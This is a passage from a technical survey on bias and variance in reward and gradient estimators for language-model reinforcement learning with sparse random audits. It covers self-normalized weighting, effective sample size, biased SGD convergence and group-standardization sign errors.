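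Studies of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's average reward from an old policy's logs, also find that accepting some bias can be worthwhile. *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking* (London, Buchholz and colleagues) reports that in synthetic tests its self-normalized estimators can be more accurate than other weighted estimators, with minimal added bias.

Jeunen argues that a well-chosen baseline is better still. For any baseline β fixed in advance, β plus the weighted average of r − β is unbiased, and the variance is lowest at

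β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

With a single audit rate, β* equals the true mean, so self-normalization matches the best baseline to leading order. With unequal rates, β* shifts from the true mean towards the rewards of rarely audited outputs, which contribute most of the noise. In the example with suspicious outputs, β* is 0.79, while the true mean is 0.5. The variance multiplied by n is 39.95 for plain weighting, 12.75 for self-normalization and 8.43 for the best baseline.

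In practice the trainer must estimate β*. Jeunen notes that estimating it from the same data brings back a bias of order 1/n, and that using a separate part of the data removes the bias. He still considers self-normalization a stable default for very small samples.

### Why a large batch may not be large enough

The approximations above assume that W̄ is close to 1. At an audit rate of 1%, a batch of 256 outputs contains 2.56 audits on average. It contains none 7.6% of the time and exactly one 19.7% of the time, so W̄ is below 0.4 in more than a quarter of batches.

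For rewards with variance σ², the variance formula then gives σ²/(np) = 0.39σ², which is too low. The true variance of the audited mean, given at least one audit, is σ² times the average of 1/k, or 0.49σ², about a quarter more. General guarantees are too loose to be useful at this sample size. Jeunen's proof bounds the probability that W̄ falls below one half by exp(−n/(2W²)), where W is the largest possible weight. With W = 100 and n = 256, the bound is 0.99. Reducing it to 5% would take about 60,000 outputs.

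A standard diagnostic is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. It ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to n, when the weights are equal. With a single audit rate, it equals the number of audits.

In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) shows how small the effective sample size can be. Owen estimates the probability that a ten-task software project with random task times takes more than 70 days. Direct simulation produced this outcome only twice in 10,000 runs. Owen first made all ten tasks four times as long on average and used weights to correct for the change. The 10,000 weighted samples had an effective sample size of about 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing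 time worked much better. With 200,000 samples, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct simulation.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) describes a similar concentration. A language model writes many candidate statistical models of a dataset, and each candidate's weight depends on how well it explains the data. For one problem about opinion polls, 568 of 1,024 candidates ran successfully, but a single candidate received essentially all the weight. Domke shows that if every value of f is within δ of μ, the leading-order variance is at most δ² E[w²]/n. For audits at a single rate, E[w²] is 1/p, so a tenth of the audit rate requires ten times as many outputs for the same accuracy.

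Unequal audit rates can also make the effective sample size misleading. In a batch of 128 suspicious and 128 ordinary outputs, the judge audits about 64 suspicious outputs, each with a weight of 2, and on average only 1.28 ordinary outputs, each with a weight of 100. If it audits one ordinary output, the effective sample size is about 5. If it audits none, which happens 28% of the time, the weights are all equal and the effective sample size is 64. The effective sample size is therefore highest when the estimate leaves out the ordinary half of the policy's outputs.

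Confidence intervals have the same weakness. If the judge audits one output, the self-normalized mean equals that output's reward, and the usual variance estimate is zero. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, note that variance estimates tend to be too small when the effective sample size is low. They replace n in the confidence interval with

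1 + n (nₑ − 1)/nₑ

As nₑ approaches 1, this does too, and the interval becomes much wider. On synthetic data, the correction reduced the number of samples needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

### When the policy can change the weights

When training reuses old outputs, the weights w = π/ν depend on the policy, unlike the weights considered so far. They change with every update, so an update can raise the estimated reward by changing the weights rather than improving the outputs.

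Swaminathan and Joachims identify this problem in plain weighting and call it propensity overfitting. Suppose there are 100 prompts with 100 possible answers each. The correct answer earns 2 and any other earns 1. The old policy chose answers uniformly at random, and the log contains one answer for each of several prompts. A new policy that always repeats the logged answers has a weight of 100 on each, so its estimated reward is at least 100, even though no policy can earn more than 2. If we subtract 2 from every reward, a policy that avoids all the logged answers has an estimate of zero, the same as a perfect policy.

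The average weight should be 1, so a large deviation is a warning sign. Swaminathan and Joachims measured the average weight on four classification datasets, training on losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. With plain weighting, the average after training was between 0 and 0.27 when all losses were positive, and between 1.23 and 5.35 when a constant shift made them negative. With self-normalization, it stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 in both cases. On one dataset, the shift reduced the test error of plain weighting from 17.3 to 2.15, while the error with self-normalization was about 2.07 either way. Both methods also clipped the weights and penalized variance, so self-normalization was not the only safeguard.

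Self-normalization has a similar weakness. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that a policy maximizes the self-normalized estimate by giving zero probability to every logged output except those with the highest reward. The policy can do this without making the highest-reward outputs likely, because lowering the probability of the others shrinks the denominator.

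Suppose the old policy chose equally among five answers to a prompt, and the log contains three of them, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.2. The two unlogged answers have rewards of 0. A new policy gives the best answer a probability of 0.02, the other two logged answers 0, and the two unlogged answers a combined 0.98. Its weights on the logged answers are 0.1, 0 and 0. The self-normalized estimate is 1, equal to the highest reward, but the policy's true average reward is 0.02. Plain weighting gives 0.033, so training on that estimate would not favor this particular change.

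Lawrence and colleagues suggest stopping training early, based on a validation set, or adding a model that predicts the rewards of unlogged outputs. In a translation experiment with simulated feedback, self-normalized weights alone raised the BLEU score, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, by 0.58 points on the test set. Adding the reward model raised it by 2.04 points.

The gradient of the self-normalized estimate explains both the benefit and the danger. If w̄ᵢ is a sample's share of the total weight and V̂ is the estimate itself, the gradient is

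Σ w̄ᵢ (rᵢ − V̂) s(yᵢ)

The division is equivalent to subtracting a baseline, a result that *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) attributes to earlier work on off-policy learning. The baseline also lowers the probability of any logged output that scores below V̂, even if that output is good in absolute terms.

For a new batch with a single audit rate, this gradient is the average, over the k audited outputs, of each output's centred advantage times its score function. Its expected value is (k − 1)/k times the true gradient, by the argument in the first section, so a batch with one audit produces no update. At p = 0.01 with 256 outputs, the expected update has the right direction but only 0.47 of the true length, compared with 0.92 when the trainer divides by the weights without differentiating the ratio.

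Fresh outputs limit the danger of a shrinking denominator, because the next batch includes the outputs that the policy has made more likely. But when audits are rare, the judge may not check any of these outputs for several batches.

### Reducing the bias

Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, reduce the bias without needing new samples or weights. BR-SNIS, short for bias-reduced self-normalized importance sampling, processes the samples in a series of pools:

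1. Combine one retained sample with N − 1 new ones to form a pool of N.
2. Compute the self-normalized estimate from the whole pool.
3. Choose one sample from the pool, with probability proportional to its weight, and retain it for the next round.
4. After enough rounds, discard the early estimates and average the rest.

Choosing the retained sample by weight makes pools with a high average weight more common. In the long run, the probability of a pool is its ordinary probability multiplied by W̄. This factor cancels the denominator of the estimate. If X̄ is the average of w f in a pool, then

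E[ W̄ · (X̄/W̄) ] = E[ X̄ ] = μ

The early rounds are biased because the first retained sample does not come from the target distribution. For values of f between −1 and 1, Cardoso and colleagues prove that the bias in round k is at most

c κᵏ⁻¹ / (N − 1), where κ = (2ω − 1)/(2ω + N − 2)

Here ω is the largest possible weight divided by the average weight, and c depends on the weights but not on N or k. The limit on the bias therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds if the weights are bounded. In a test with 16,384 samples, the method reduced the bias almost tenfold and raised the mean squared error by about 20%. Discarding fewer early estimates reduced the bias to about a third and raised the error by 10%.

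This is useful when the bias matters more than a modest increase in variance and there are plenty of samples, so it suits sparse audits less well. In the example with suspicious outputs, the judge audits about 65 of 256, and ω among the audited outputs is 25.5. Using all 65 as one pool limits the bias to c/64. Dividing them into eight rounds with pools of nine gives κ = 0.86, and even in the last round the limit is about c/23, because the smaller pools loosen the limit more than the extra rounds tighten it. These are upper limits, so the actual bias could still be smaller with eight rounds.

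### A limit on the variance

Better sampling cannot remove all the variance of the usual self-normalized estimate. With plain weighting and a non-negative f, sampling outputs in proportion to π(y) f(y) would make w f equal to μ for every sample, and the variance would be zero. This ideal requires knowing μ, but a good sampler can approach it. For self-normalization, the best sampler draws outputs in proportion to π(y)|f(y) − μ|, and its leading-order variance is

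( E|f − μ| )² / n

where the average is over π. For pass/fail rewards this is 4q²(1 − q)²/n. At a success rate of 50%, it equals 0.25/n, the same as sampling directly from the policy without weights.

Owen removes this limit with a different estimator. The true average is the value of μ for which w(f − μ) averages to zero. For each candidate μ, Owen splits f − μ into its positive and negative parts and estimates the average of each from its own set of samples. The final estimate is the candidate at which the two averages are equal. Because each part is non-negative, a suitable sampler can estimate its average with variance near zero, so the variance of the final estimate can also approach zero in the large-sample limit.

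Owen proves this result but does not build or test a sampler. For pass/fail rewards, the ideal pair would draw only correct outputs for one set and only wrong outputs for the other. To come close to that, a trainer would need to predict the judge's verdicts accurately. A trainer with such predictions could also use them as the reward and correct them with the audits.

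## How bias and variance add up over many updates

Training makes hundreds or thousands of updates. Noise partly cancels across them, but a bias that always points the same way accumulates. A bias that hardly matters in one update can therefore determine the final policy after a long run.

### Averaging estimates of a fixed gradient

Suppose the trainer makes T independent estimates of the same gradient, each with bias b and variance V. Their average still has bias b, and its variance is V/T, so

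mean squared error = b² + V/T

The table compares an estimator with a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1 to an unbiased estimator with a variance of 10.

| Estimates T | Error of the biased average | Error of the unbiased average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 900 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.001 |

The errors are equal at T = 900, which is the difference in variance (9) divided by the squared bias (0.01). The biased estimator has lower error before that point and higher error after it, and its error never falls below 0.01, however many updates are made.

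The crossover can come much sooner. In the third section, the trainer estimated a gap of 0.4 between outputs that score 1.0 and outputs that score 0.6, with p = 0.1. A cap of 8 lowers the average estimate by 0.2 and reduces the variance for one output of each kind from 12.24 to 9. The capped estimate is more accurate only with fewer than 3.24/0.04 = 81 outputs of each kind. A run that samples 16 of each per update passes that number in its sixth update.

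### What the arithmetic leaves out

The policy changes after every update, and the bias changes with it. With a cap of 5 at p = 0.1, for example, the bias grows as the policy improves, from zero while every output scores below 0.5 to as large as the gradient once they all score above 0.5.

Large noise can also have lasting effects. Suppose the policy chooses the cautious and ambitious coding styles from the second section equally often, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the ambitious style. At an audit rate of 1%, an audited cautious output has a scaled reward of 40. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no baseline, an update from that output alone lowers the log-odds by 0.2 × 40 × 0.5 = 4, which reduces the probability of the ambitious style from 50% to 1.8%. The judge now sees an ambitious output about once in every 5,600 outputs instead of once in 200, and the expected gradient is 14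 times smaller. The policy may therefore need a very long time to recover, even though the update was unbiased.

Finally, a change of scale adds to the bias in the formula, even though a different learning rate can undo it. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) makes the same point about compressed gradients. One compression method keeps k of the gradient's d components, chosen at random, and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying the result by d/k makes it unbiased, but the scaled and unscaled versions are equivalent when their step sizes are well tuned.

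### What convergence theory proves

Convergence theorems allow the gradient to change during training. Ajalloeian and Stich study stochastic gradient descent, which lowers a loss by taking small steps along noisy gradient estimates. (Raising the expected reward is the same as lowering its negative.) They assume that the squared length of the bias is at most

κ · (squared length of the gradient) + ζ²

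with κ below 1. The first part disappears as the gradient does, but the second may remain. Let D be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, γ the step size, σ² the variance of the noise, and L a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. If the steps are small enough, the average squared gradient over T updates is at most

( 2D/(Tγ) + γLσ² + ζ² ) / (1 − κ)

More updates shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but neither affects ζ². If ζ is zero, training can still reach a point where the gradient vanishes, but it needs up to 1/(1 − κ) times as many updates as with unbiased gradients, or up to the square of that factor when noise dominates. If ζ is positive, training may stop improving at a squared gradient norm of ζ²/(1 − κ). Ajalloeian and Stich construct a case where it stops at exactly this value, so no general guarantee can give a lower one.

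Bias can prevent training from converging. In one example, the slope of the loss is never steeper than 1 and the gradient has a constant bias of 2. From some starting points, the parameter moves away from the minimum forever, whatever the step size. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) covers a wider class of biased estimators, and its general bound contains a constant that more updates or smaller steps can't remove.

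The bound suggests a much later crossover than T = 900. With D = L = 1, κ = 0 and the best step size for each estimator, the first two terms add up to 2σ√(2/T). This falls like 1/√T instead of 1/T because noisier estimates require smaller steps, which slow progress. With the biases and variances from the table, the biased estimator has the smaller bound until about 370,000 updates. Both bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove which estimator is better. Ajalloeian and Stich prove a faster rate, close to 1/T, for cases where the gradient is always large when the loss is far from its minimum.

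With a constant step size, noise can completely hide the effect of a small bias. In one test on a ten-dimensional problem, a small bias affected the final error only when the gradient had no noise.

A small gradient also doesn't imply a high reward. After the unlucky update in the coding example, the policy is worse, yet the squared gradient is about 200 times smaller than before.

Of the transforms in the earlier sections, shrinking the whole gradient by a constant factor satisfies the theorem's assumptions with ζ = 0, but weighting prompts unequally usually does not. At the best compromise between prompts, their gradients cancel, but the reweighted gradients generally don't, which leaves an error floor. This floor disappears if the policy can solve every prompt, because each prompt's gradient is then zero at the optimum.

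Limiting the penalty for hacks to −1 can violate the assumptions. In the group of eight from the third section, the limit changed a hack's average advantage from −0.5 to +0.19. That error of 0.69 is larger in magnitude than the correct value, and averaging over more updates cannot correct the sign.

### Bias that shrinks during training

If larger samples reduce the bias, the trainer can remove the error floor by sampling more as training proceeds. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, prove this for Adagrad and RMSProp, two optimizers that divide each component of the gradient by a running measure of its past size. After n updates, the expected squared gradient is at most of order

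(log n)/√n + bₙ

where bₙ comes from the bias. A constant bias leaves a constant bₙ. If the bias at update n shrinks like n^(−1/4), the rate is the same as for an unbiased gradient, and a bias that shrinks faster does not improve it.

Self-normalized weights have a bias of order 1/N for N samples, so N must grow like n^(1/4) at update n. Ignoring constants, that is 10 samples at update 10,000, and an average of about 8 per update until then. Surendran and colleagues tested such schedules on a generative image model whose gradient uses self-normalized weights. Growing N like √n reduced the loss fastest per update, but n^(1/4) was fastest in computing time. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) studies this trade-off more generally, for problems where reducing bias takes more computation.

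The theorem for Adagrad and RMSProp requires that the gradient estimates be bounded and that the divisor not depend on the current gradient. Common implementations include the current gradient in the divisor, which brings back the bias Li and colleagues warn about. The theorem also does not cover Adam, a popular optimizer for language models.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) proves a similar result for any estimator whose error vanishes as its sample grows. With large enough samples, the convergence rates resemble those for unbiased gradients. The result applies to self-normalized weights, and to a limit on the average gradient's length if the true gradient is shorter than the limit. It does not apply to a cap on each scaled reward, because a larger batch does not change the bias from the cap. To reduce that bias, the trainer would have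 to raise the cap or the audit rate.

Bias can also shrink because the policy settles. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a method whose objective adapts during training converges to the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, and argues that the bias vanishes as the policy stabilizes. By contrast, the bias from capping rewards can remain after the policy stops changing.

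Some biased estimators converge faster than unbiased ones. *On Biased Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2019) shows this for methods that reuse earlier gradients, where allowing bias greatly reduces the mean squared error. This is good evidence that fast training does not require an unbiased estimator, but those methods control their bias in a way that a fixed cap does not.

### When the objective itself is nonlinear

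So far the goal has been to maximize an expected reward, and the nonlinear step came from how the trainer processed it. In the problem that Ganesh and Aggarwal study, the goal itself is a concave function f of several expected rewards J₁, J₂ and so on. By the chain rule, its gradient is

Σ (∂f/∂Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ

Each derivative ∂f/∂Jᵢ is a weight on one of the rewards, and plugging in estimated rewards biases it, as the second section explained.

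For example, let f = log(0.1 + J₁) + log(0.1 + J₂). The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so J₁ = 0.5, and the second is always 0.4. The correct weights are the derivatives of f, 1/0.6 = 1.67 and 1/0.5 = 2. When J₁ is estimated from one trajectory, the weight on the first reward is 10 or 0.91, which averages to 5.45. The update then gives the first reward much more weight on average, although the second is lower and should have more. The average weight on the first reward falls to 1.82 with ten trajectories and 1.68 with a hundred. If f were quadratic, its derivatives would be linear, so an independent, unbiased estimate of the rewards would cause no bias.

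Random audits increase this bias. At p = 0.01, the variance of the first reward rises from 0.25 to 49.75. To leading order, the trainer needs 199 times as many outputs to keep the bias the same, so it performs about twice as many audits as under full checking.

Ganesh and Aggarwal count the trajectories needed to bring the objective within ε of its best value. When the bias shrinks only as 1/√B with a batch of B trajectories, each update needs a batch of order 1/ε², and earlier analyses required 1/ε⁴ trajectories in total. Maximizing an ordinary expected reward takes about 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, these totals are 100 million and 10,000 trajectories.

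Their random-level estimator, described in the second section, removes this extra sampling. With a maximum batch of 1/ε² = 10,000, it uses only about 13 trajectories per update on average to estimate the weights. The estimate is much noisier than one from a full batch, so the steps must be small, of order ε. Small steps are enough to control the noise because the convergence bound multiplies the noise, but not the bias, by the step size. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the same technique for other problems, with expected computation and variance that grow only logarithmically as the bias falls.

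If f is smooth enough that the bias shrinks like 1/B, about 1/ε updates with 1/ε trajectories each are enough, without a special estimator.

Both results assume that the policy remains sensitive to every direction in parameter space. This excludes policies that have almost stopped producing some outputs, like the coding policy after its unlucky update. The guarantees therefore don't show whether a very noisy estimator is safe in practice.

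In audited training, the goal is linear in the judge's reward. The trainer adds the nonlinear function and applies it to each scaled reward before averaging, so the expected update follows the effective reward at any batch size. Removing the function eliminates the bias without extra samples, but in Ganesh and Aggarwal's problem it would change the goal. They note that the plug-in bias disappears when f(x) = x, the ordinary objective.

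### A comparison in language-model training

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compare a plug-in estimator with an unbiased one for a nonlinear objective. They minimize the expected number of attempts before a correct answer, counting at most five. For a prompt with failure rate u = 1 − q, the correct weight on ∇q is

1 + 2u + 3u² + 4u³

The plug-in version estimates u from the whole group. The unbiased version leaves out the output whose advantage it is computing. For example, it estimates u² as the fraction of pairs of other outputs in which both are wrong.

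With pass/fail rewards and full checking, the plug-in bias changes only the weight each prompt gets. In groups of eight, the average weight is 5.8 instead of 8.1 at a 10% success rate, and 3.0 instead of 3.25 at 50%. The update therefore emphasizes hard prompts less than it should, but it also avoids some very large advantages. In a group with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of 6.8, compared with 10 in the unbiased version.

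Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With 16 prompts per batch, the plug-in version scored an average of 2.6 points above GRPO over five benchmarks, while the unbiased version scored 1.5 points below GRPO. With 32 prompts and a higher limit on answer length, the plug-in version beat GRPO by 2.4 points and the unbiased version beat it by 1.2. These results are consistent with noise lowering the unbiased version's scores. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because the length limit changed along with the batch size and the scores come from the best checkpoint on the same benchmarks.

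### When theory favours each estimator

The direction of the expected update matters most. If the bias reverses it, lower variance makes the policy move in the wrong direction more consistently. If the bias mainly changes the scale, the trainer can adjust the learning rate and choose the less noisy estimator.

When the bias changes the update direction only moderately, the biased estimator is in theory the better choice early in training, while the gradient is still large compared with the bias. The case for it is stronger if the trainer cannot take steps small enough to average out the noise, and this limit may explain why noise hurt accuracy in some of Li and colleagues' runs. An unbiased estimator has the advantage late in a long run with small steps, because a constant bias grows relative to the shrinking gradient.

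A trainer can also start with a biased estimator and reduce its bias later. For example, with scores between 0 and 1 and p = 0.1, a cap that gradually rises to 10 limits the noise at first and has no effect by the end. The best time to raise the cap depends on how large the bias is at the current policy, which the trainer would have to measure.

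## What exact calculations and frozen samples show

Bias is hard to isolate in a full training run because the policy changes after every update and noise alone can send two runs of the same method to different results. Holding the policy fixed removes these complications. If the problem is small enough, a researcher can list every possible group of outputs and calculate the expected update exactly. This is impossible for a language model, but the researcher can check every output in one sample, compute the gradient, and repeat the random selection thousands of times on the same sample. If the method is unbiased, the average of the repeated estimates should match the gradient from the full check.

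### A safe action and a risky one

*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) calculates the expected update for a policy with two actions. The safe action always pays 0.9. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. The policy chooses each action half the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the risky one. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.025, so training should make the risky action less likely.

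Gupta compares drawing the risky action's payment separately for each risky output in a group (independent draws) with drawing it once for all of them (a shared draw). The chance that any single output receives a given reward is the same in both cases. The table gives the expected updates, where a positive number means a push towards the risky action.

| Group size K | Standardized, independent draws | Standardized, shared draw | Centred, either case |
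|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.150 | +0.150 | −0.013 |
| 4 | +0.187 | +0.242 | −0.019 |
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 32 | −0.060 | +0.295 | −0.024 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

Centring alone always gives the update the right sign. With independent draws, the standardized update has the wrong sign at group sizes up to 16 and the right sign at 32 and 64. The protection against a wrong sign that holds for pass/fail rewards does not apply here, because there are three possible rewards.

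To see where the wrong sign comes from, take a group of eight with four outputs of each kind and independent draws.

| Risky outputs that pay | Probability | Standard deviation of rewards | Centred update | Standardized update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.050 | +0.025 | +0.500 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.315 | −0.038 | −0.119 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.406 | −0.100 | −0.246 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.447 | −0.163 | −0.364 |
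| 0 | 0.002 | 0.450 | −0.225 | −0.500 |
| Average | | | −0.025 | +0.108 |

When all four risky outputs succeed, the rewards differ by only 0.1, and dividing by their small standard deviation multiplies the update by 20. When one fails, the division multiplies the update by only about three, so the frequent small gain outweighs the larger losses. The risky outputs are less likely to all succeed in bigger groups. In an evenly split group, the chance is 41% for eight outputs, 17% for sixteen and 3% for thirty-two.

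As the group grows, the update with independent draws approaches −0.087. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees the right direction only in the large-group limit and does not cover the shared draw.

### When one draw decides the whole group

With a shared draw, a group contains at most two different rewards, and standardizing two values keeps only which one is higher. A risky payment of 1 beats the safe 0.9 by 0.1, and a payment of 0 loses by 0.9, but both produce updates of the same size. Gupta proves that the expected update is

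(probability that the risky action wins − probability that it loses) × S

where S is a positive number that depends on the group size and on how often the policy chooses each action. Here the first factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and S approaches 0.5 in large groups, so the update approaches +0.3. The theorem holds for any distribution of the risky payment with a finite mean. If the payment is 0 or 1, the update favours the risky action whenever its success rate is above one half, even if the safe action pays 0.99.

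The same formula explains why the size of the penalty made no difference to whole-group audits of the four hacks and four failures in the fourth section. The hacks score higher than the failures when the judge does not audit the group and lower when it does. Whole-group audits can also discourage good outputs. Suppose a model can either admit that it has no solution, for an automatic reward of 0.5, or submit a correct program worth 1 that needs an audit. If the judge audits all the programs in a group with probability 0.1, their scaled reward is 10 or 0, which averages to the correct 1. But the programs score higher than the admissions in only one group out of ten, so the expected standardized update makes the model more likely to give up.

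The noise from a shared draw also persists as groups get larger. In Gupta's example, the standard deviation of the standardized update approaches 0.4 with a shared draw and zero with independent draws. Averaging over many groups reduces the noise, but the average converges to the wrong value.

Centring keeps the expected update in the right direction when the draw is shared, but sharing makes the update noisier. Gupta's variance formulas give the centred update from one group of 64 a standard deviation of 0.018 with independent draws and 0.098 with a shared draw, compared with a mean of −0.025. The trainer needs about two groups in the first case and 64 in the second for the average update to lie two standard errors below zero.

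Shared draws can arise by accident. AI agents in a group often make identical calls to a software tool, and a cache saves work by running the call once and reusing the result. Gupta tested an existing cache, TVCache, with 32 scripted agents, half making one call and half making another. The cache ran each call once, so all 16 agents that made the second call received the same result, although repeated runs would have given different ones. This is not a design fault, because TVCache is designed for tools that always return the same output in the same situation. Gupta did not measure any effect on training.

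### How often the sign is wrong

Gupta repeated the calculation for 540 configurations, combining six group sizes, three probabilities of choosing the risky action, five safe payments and six success rates. The standardized update had the wrong sign in 54 configurations with independent draws and in 108 with a shared draw, while the centred update never had the wrong sign. The results come from exact sums over all outcomes, and they matched those of a separate program that lists outcomes in order on a sample of small cases.

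Gupta warns against reading the fractions as real-world rates. The shared case shows how they depend on the choice of grid. Its sign depends only on the safe payment and the success rate, and six of the grid's 30 combinations of these (20%) give the wrong sign. A fine, even grid over all values between 0 and 1 would give 25%, and other grids could give almost any figure.

### Bias as an angle

With one parameter, an expected update points either the right way or the wrong way. With many parameters, bias can turn it by any angle. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They call the cosine between the expected update and the true gradient the alignment. Their noise scale is the variance of a single estimate divided by the squared length of the expected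 update. For a batch of B independent estimates,

expected cosine ≈ alignment / √(1 + noise scale / B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise, but the cosine cannot exceed the alignment. Unlike mean squared error, the cosine does not depend on the gradient's scale, so it suits optimizers such as AdamW, which are largely insensitive to that scale.

The formula shows when a biased estimator is worth using. Suppose a biased estimator has an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 100, while an unbiased one has a noise scale of 1,000. At a batch size of 100, the expected cosine is 0.67 for the biased estimator and 0.30 for the unbiased one. The unbiased estimator overtakes the biased one only at a batch size of about 8,200, and its advantage never exceeds 0.05.

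Wei and colleagues developed the measure to compare GRPO with PPO. Their version of PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. This lowers the noise but adds bias when the critic's predictions are wrong. Their gradient measurements on two simulated control tasks support this account. They also found higher noise scales in longer tasks, so reducing variance is more valuable there.

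Standardization does not always involve such a trade. In the three-output example that Yang and colleagues constructed, the 11-degree error gives an alignment of 0.982. The noise scale, counted in groups of two, is 2.4 with standardization and 2.0 with centring. Standardization is therefore both biased and noisier here, but the harm is small. With ten groups per batch, the expected cosine is about 0.88 with standardization and 0.91 with centring.

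### Repeating the random selection on a fixed sample

Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, apply the second kind of test to a language model. Their method saves computation by leaving some responses unfinished. The model writes the first 256 tokens of 16 responses to a prompt, and small prediction networks estimate how likely each response is to succeed and how much computation it would take to finish. The trainer uses these estimates to give each response i a probability tᵢ of being completed, then randomly selects which responses to complete according to these probabilities.

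An unfinished response has no reward and no complete score function, so it drops out of every comparison. Nomand and colleagues therefore write the gradient with a leave-one-out baseline as an average over pairs of responses:

average of ½ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(s(yᵢ) − s(yⱼ))

A pair is available only if the model completes both responses, which happens with probability tᵢtⱼ when the draws are independent. Dividing each available pair's term by tᵢtⱼ makes the estimate unbiased. Random audits are simpler, because every output is already complete and the trainer can correct each reward using its own audit probability.

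For the frozen test, Nomand and colleagues completed all 16 responses, stored the exact pair average for a fixed block of parameters, and drew the random selection 50,000 times. The measured bias is the length of the average error. Even an unbiased estimator would not score exactly zero, because 50,000 draws leave some noise. Its measured bias should be roughly

√( variance / number of draws )

For the PAIR estimator, the noise level is √(0.145/50,000) = 0.0017. The table compares the measurements with this value. Each method generated about 46% of the text needed to complete every response.

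| Selection and weighting | Measured bias | Expected from noise alone | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, weighted | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 0.154 |
| PAIR's probabilities, weighted by pair | 0.0019 | 0.0017 | 0.145 |
| Weighted by single responses only | 0.0094 | 0.0018 | 0.168 |
| Adaptive probabilities, unweighted | 0.0227 | 0.0010 | 0.050 |

The PAIR estimator's measured bias of 0.0019 is therefore about what an unbiased estimator would show, and its difference from the 0.0012 in the first row is not meaningful. The unweighted estimator's bias is 23 times its noise level, too large to be explained by noise. Using the wrong probabilities, as in the third row, leaves a smaller but still clear bias.

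The unweighted estimator nevertheless has about a third of the PAIR estimator's mean squared error. Its squared bias is 0.0005, or 1% of its mean squared error of 0.050. By the arithmetic of the previous section, the PAIR estimator would become more accurate only after averaging about 185 draws. For a single update, the unweighted estimator's lower error is a strong argument for accepting its bias.

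Two other results in the paper weaken that argument. In the first, the PAIR estimator had a cosine of 0.991 with the complete gradient, compared with 0.941 for the unweighted estimator. An estimate can have a larger total error but a better direction if most of its error is in its length. But error in length may not be the whole explanation, because self-normalized weights, which should remove much of the variation in length, reduced the mean squared error only from 0.145 to 0.139 in a separate comparison.

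That separate comparison, an ablation table, also reverses the ranking by mean squared error. Removing the pair correction raises the error from 0.145 to 0.218 in the ablation, whereas it lowered the error to 0.050 in the frozen test. The target is mathematically the same in both, but the frozen test used one fixed set of responses, while the ablation refers to more than one frozen checkpoint of Qwen3-1.7B.

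"Unweighted" may also mean different things in the two tables, since the paper's appendix analyses two versions. One divides the sum over available pairs by the total number of pairs, 120. If every response had a 46% chance of completion, this would shrink the expected estimate to 21% of its correct length without changing its direction. The other divides by the number of available pairs, which causes bias when responses have unequal chances of completion but not when the chances are equal. Nomand and colleagues do not say which version either table uses, nor do they explain the discrepancy. Their proof and the measurement both show that unweighted selection is biased, but its lower mean squared error may be specific to one set of responses.

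### Departures from the unbiased estimator

Nomand and colleagues also derive what happens to their guarantee when a trainer adds the usual practical steps. If the trainer limits the weights to at most U, each pair's expected contribution is multiplied by

min( 1, U tᵢtⱼ )

By default, no response has a completion probability below 0.08, so the rarest pair has a probability of 0.0064 and a weight of 156. Limiting the weight to 50 reduces that pair's expected contribution to 32% of the correct amount, and limiting it to 20 reduces the contribution to 13%. Pairs with weights below the limit keep their full contribution. Like self-normalization, clipping the weights changes how much pairs count without shrinking the differences between rewards.

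As with random audits, dividing by the wrong probability distorts the weights. This can happen unnoticed if the trainer redraws whenever fewer than two responses are complete, because redrawing raises the true probabilities above the recorded ones. The paper's estimator instead counts such draws as zero, and the larger weights in other draws compensate for them.

Self-normalization and standardization both remove the guarantee of unbiasedness because they turn the estimate into a ratio of two random quantities. The paper does not quantify the bias from standardization, but Gupta's example shows it can be large enough to reverse the update. With PPO's clipping, the estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only at the policy that generated the data.

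### From one update to a moving policy

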